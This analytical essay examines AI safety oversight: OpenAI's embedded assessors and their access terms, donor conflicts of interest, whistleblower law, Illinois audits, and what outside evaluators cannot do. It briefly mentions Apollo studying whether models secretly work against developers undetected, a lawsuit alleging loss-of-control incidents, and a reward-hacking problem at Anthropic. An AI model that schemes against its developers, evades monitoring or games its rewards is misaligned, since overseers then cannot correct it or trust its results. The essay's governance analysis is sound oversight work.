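On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cooling-off periods, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors will see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each is studying.

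Apollo's terms are the best documented. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

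Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

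The assessors also have different jobs. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but its role sounds more like consulting than auditing. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed.

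Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He is right, because someone who can't read internal messages or freely approach colleagues doesn't have an employee's access. Still, OpenAI has signed agreements with credible critics, whose reports will show how much they could see.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens | Anthropic | Anthropic or METR |
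| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Accenture |
| OpenAI's assessors | Donors pay for METR; OpenAI supplies Apollo's compute | OpenAI | OpenAI or the assessor |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and philanthropists | Developers, if a project needs private models | The funders, by not renewing it |
| OpenAI's 2023 grants | OpenAI and Schmidt | OpenAI, if a project needs private models | OpenAI |
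| British and American institutes | Taxpayers | Developers, mainly by agreement | Governments can cut the budget; developers can withdraw access |

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has some protection because ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, but perhaps less when the public is paying attention to something else.

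### Donors who own shares in developers

METR's rules keep out developers' money, but a donor's wealth may still depend on a developer. Kevin Bass, a hostile critic of Anthropic, claimed on X in September 2026 that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier (Bass, 2026). These figures are unverified. Good Ventures is one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and Bass concludes that many safety organisations would suffer if Anthropic failed, so they can't judge it impartially.

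Bass goes too far in saying that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR's published list of supporters is incomplete, but it doesn't name Good Ventures. It does include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees doesn't cover developers' investors.

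This gives evaluators a fairly weak reason to soften a particular report. If bad news lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, a foundation with $7.7 billion of its shares would lose $385 million on paper, but it could still easily afford a grant of a few million dollars to the evaluator that published the news. Foundations can also sell shares and buy other investments, which is easier now that Anthropic is public. METR does publish unfavourable findings, such as a May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report, which said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and criticised its use of a staff survey (METR, 2026).

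Shared assumptions are harder to rule out. When a few donors supply much of the money, they also decide which questions get studied and which critics can earn a living. Gyges points out that METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it uses a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. That standard may be too strict for a field with so few experts, but the ties are a good reason to have more than one evaluator.

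Dependence on a few donors also makes funding unstable. The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September 2022. When FTX collapsed two months later, the charity's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

Anthropic's stock market listing could make safety groups more dependent on a single company. Its founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and the company matches employees' donations. METR can't accept donations from current Anthropic employees, but other safety organisations may. A fall in Anthropic's share price could then reduce the budgets of its own safety teams and of outside groups at the same time.

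### Protecting employees who speak up

Outside evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees may be more careful about what they tell OpenAI's new assessors.

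California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these people. It covers employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

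Employees can take these reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues who can investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped Balesni and Korbak much. A researcher whose only complaint is that managers refused a request for 1,600 chips would also struggle to qualify, because a shortage of chips is rarely a specific and substantial danger in itself.

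SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. The company must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and quarterly updates on these reports to its officers and directors. This gives a safety researcher a legal route to the board, though the directors may see only a summary.

European whistleblower rules cover more people, including contractors and former employees. They have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked developers for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for protection if that failed and they went public.

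Companies could add protections without waiting for a law. They could give their own researchers the publication rights that METR has at Anthropic, with a short list of reasons for redaction and permission to say when something is missing. Under those rules, Google's reviewers could still have removed a trade secret from a paper, but they could not have insisted on a positive tone. Companies could also give a safety lead the right to take a finding directly to independent directors, as heads of internal audit do.

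### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois' SB 315 will introduce annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Their main advantage over embedded evaluation is that a developer can't simply end them when they become inconvenient.

But Gujarat's factories also had compulsory annual audits by outside firms, and the auditors falsely reported 29% of the readings as within the limit. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois could have the same problem. Having a second auditor repeat part of the work would be a relatively cheap way to find out. The state would also have to be willing to punish a developer for a bad result, since the threat of punishment is probably why Gujarat's factories cut their emissions. Annual audits may also be too infrequent for the pace of model releases.

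In a lawsuit, an American court can order a company to hand over internal records that no invited evaluator could demand. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. But lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong, and they can take years.

### What outside evaluators can't do

Outside evaluators can't replace an internal team's daily access. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people can test a company's claims or investigate an incident, but it can't watch every training run and rewrite the faulty parts. An evaluator who arrived a month after Anthropic's February 2026 reward-hacking problem could have explained it, but would have been too late to save any training time.

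Evaluators also depend on the internal team's work. METR, for example, could criticise Anthropic's staff survey, but Anthropic would have to run a better one. Safety staff build many of the tests and monitoring systems that outsiders examine, and they know which results looked strange. If a company cuts its safety team, its evaluators will have less evidence to check and fewer people to ask.

Outside evaluators also can't keep a safety team funded. If Anthropic halved its alignment team, METR could report the cut but couldn't restore the lost jobs or chips. A manager might even argue that, with outside evaluators, the company needs fewer safety staff of its own.

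Evaluators could make such cuts much harder to hide. METR examined internal data on headcount and training compute for its November report, and it could also ask what budget the safety team requested and what was refused. If Anthropic let METR publish those figures, outsiders could learn about a shortage of chips while the team still existed, instead of after its leaders had resigned.
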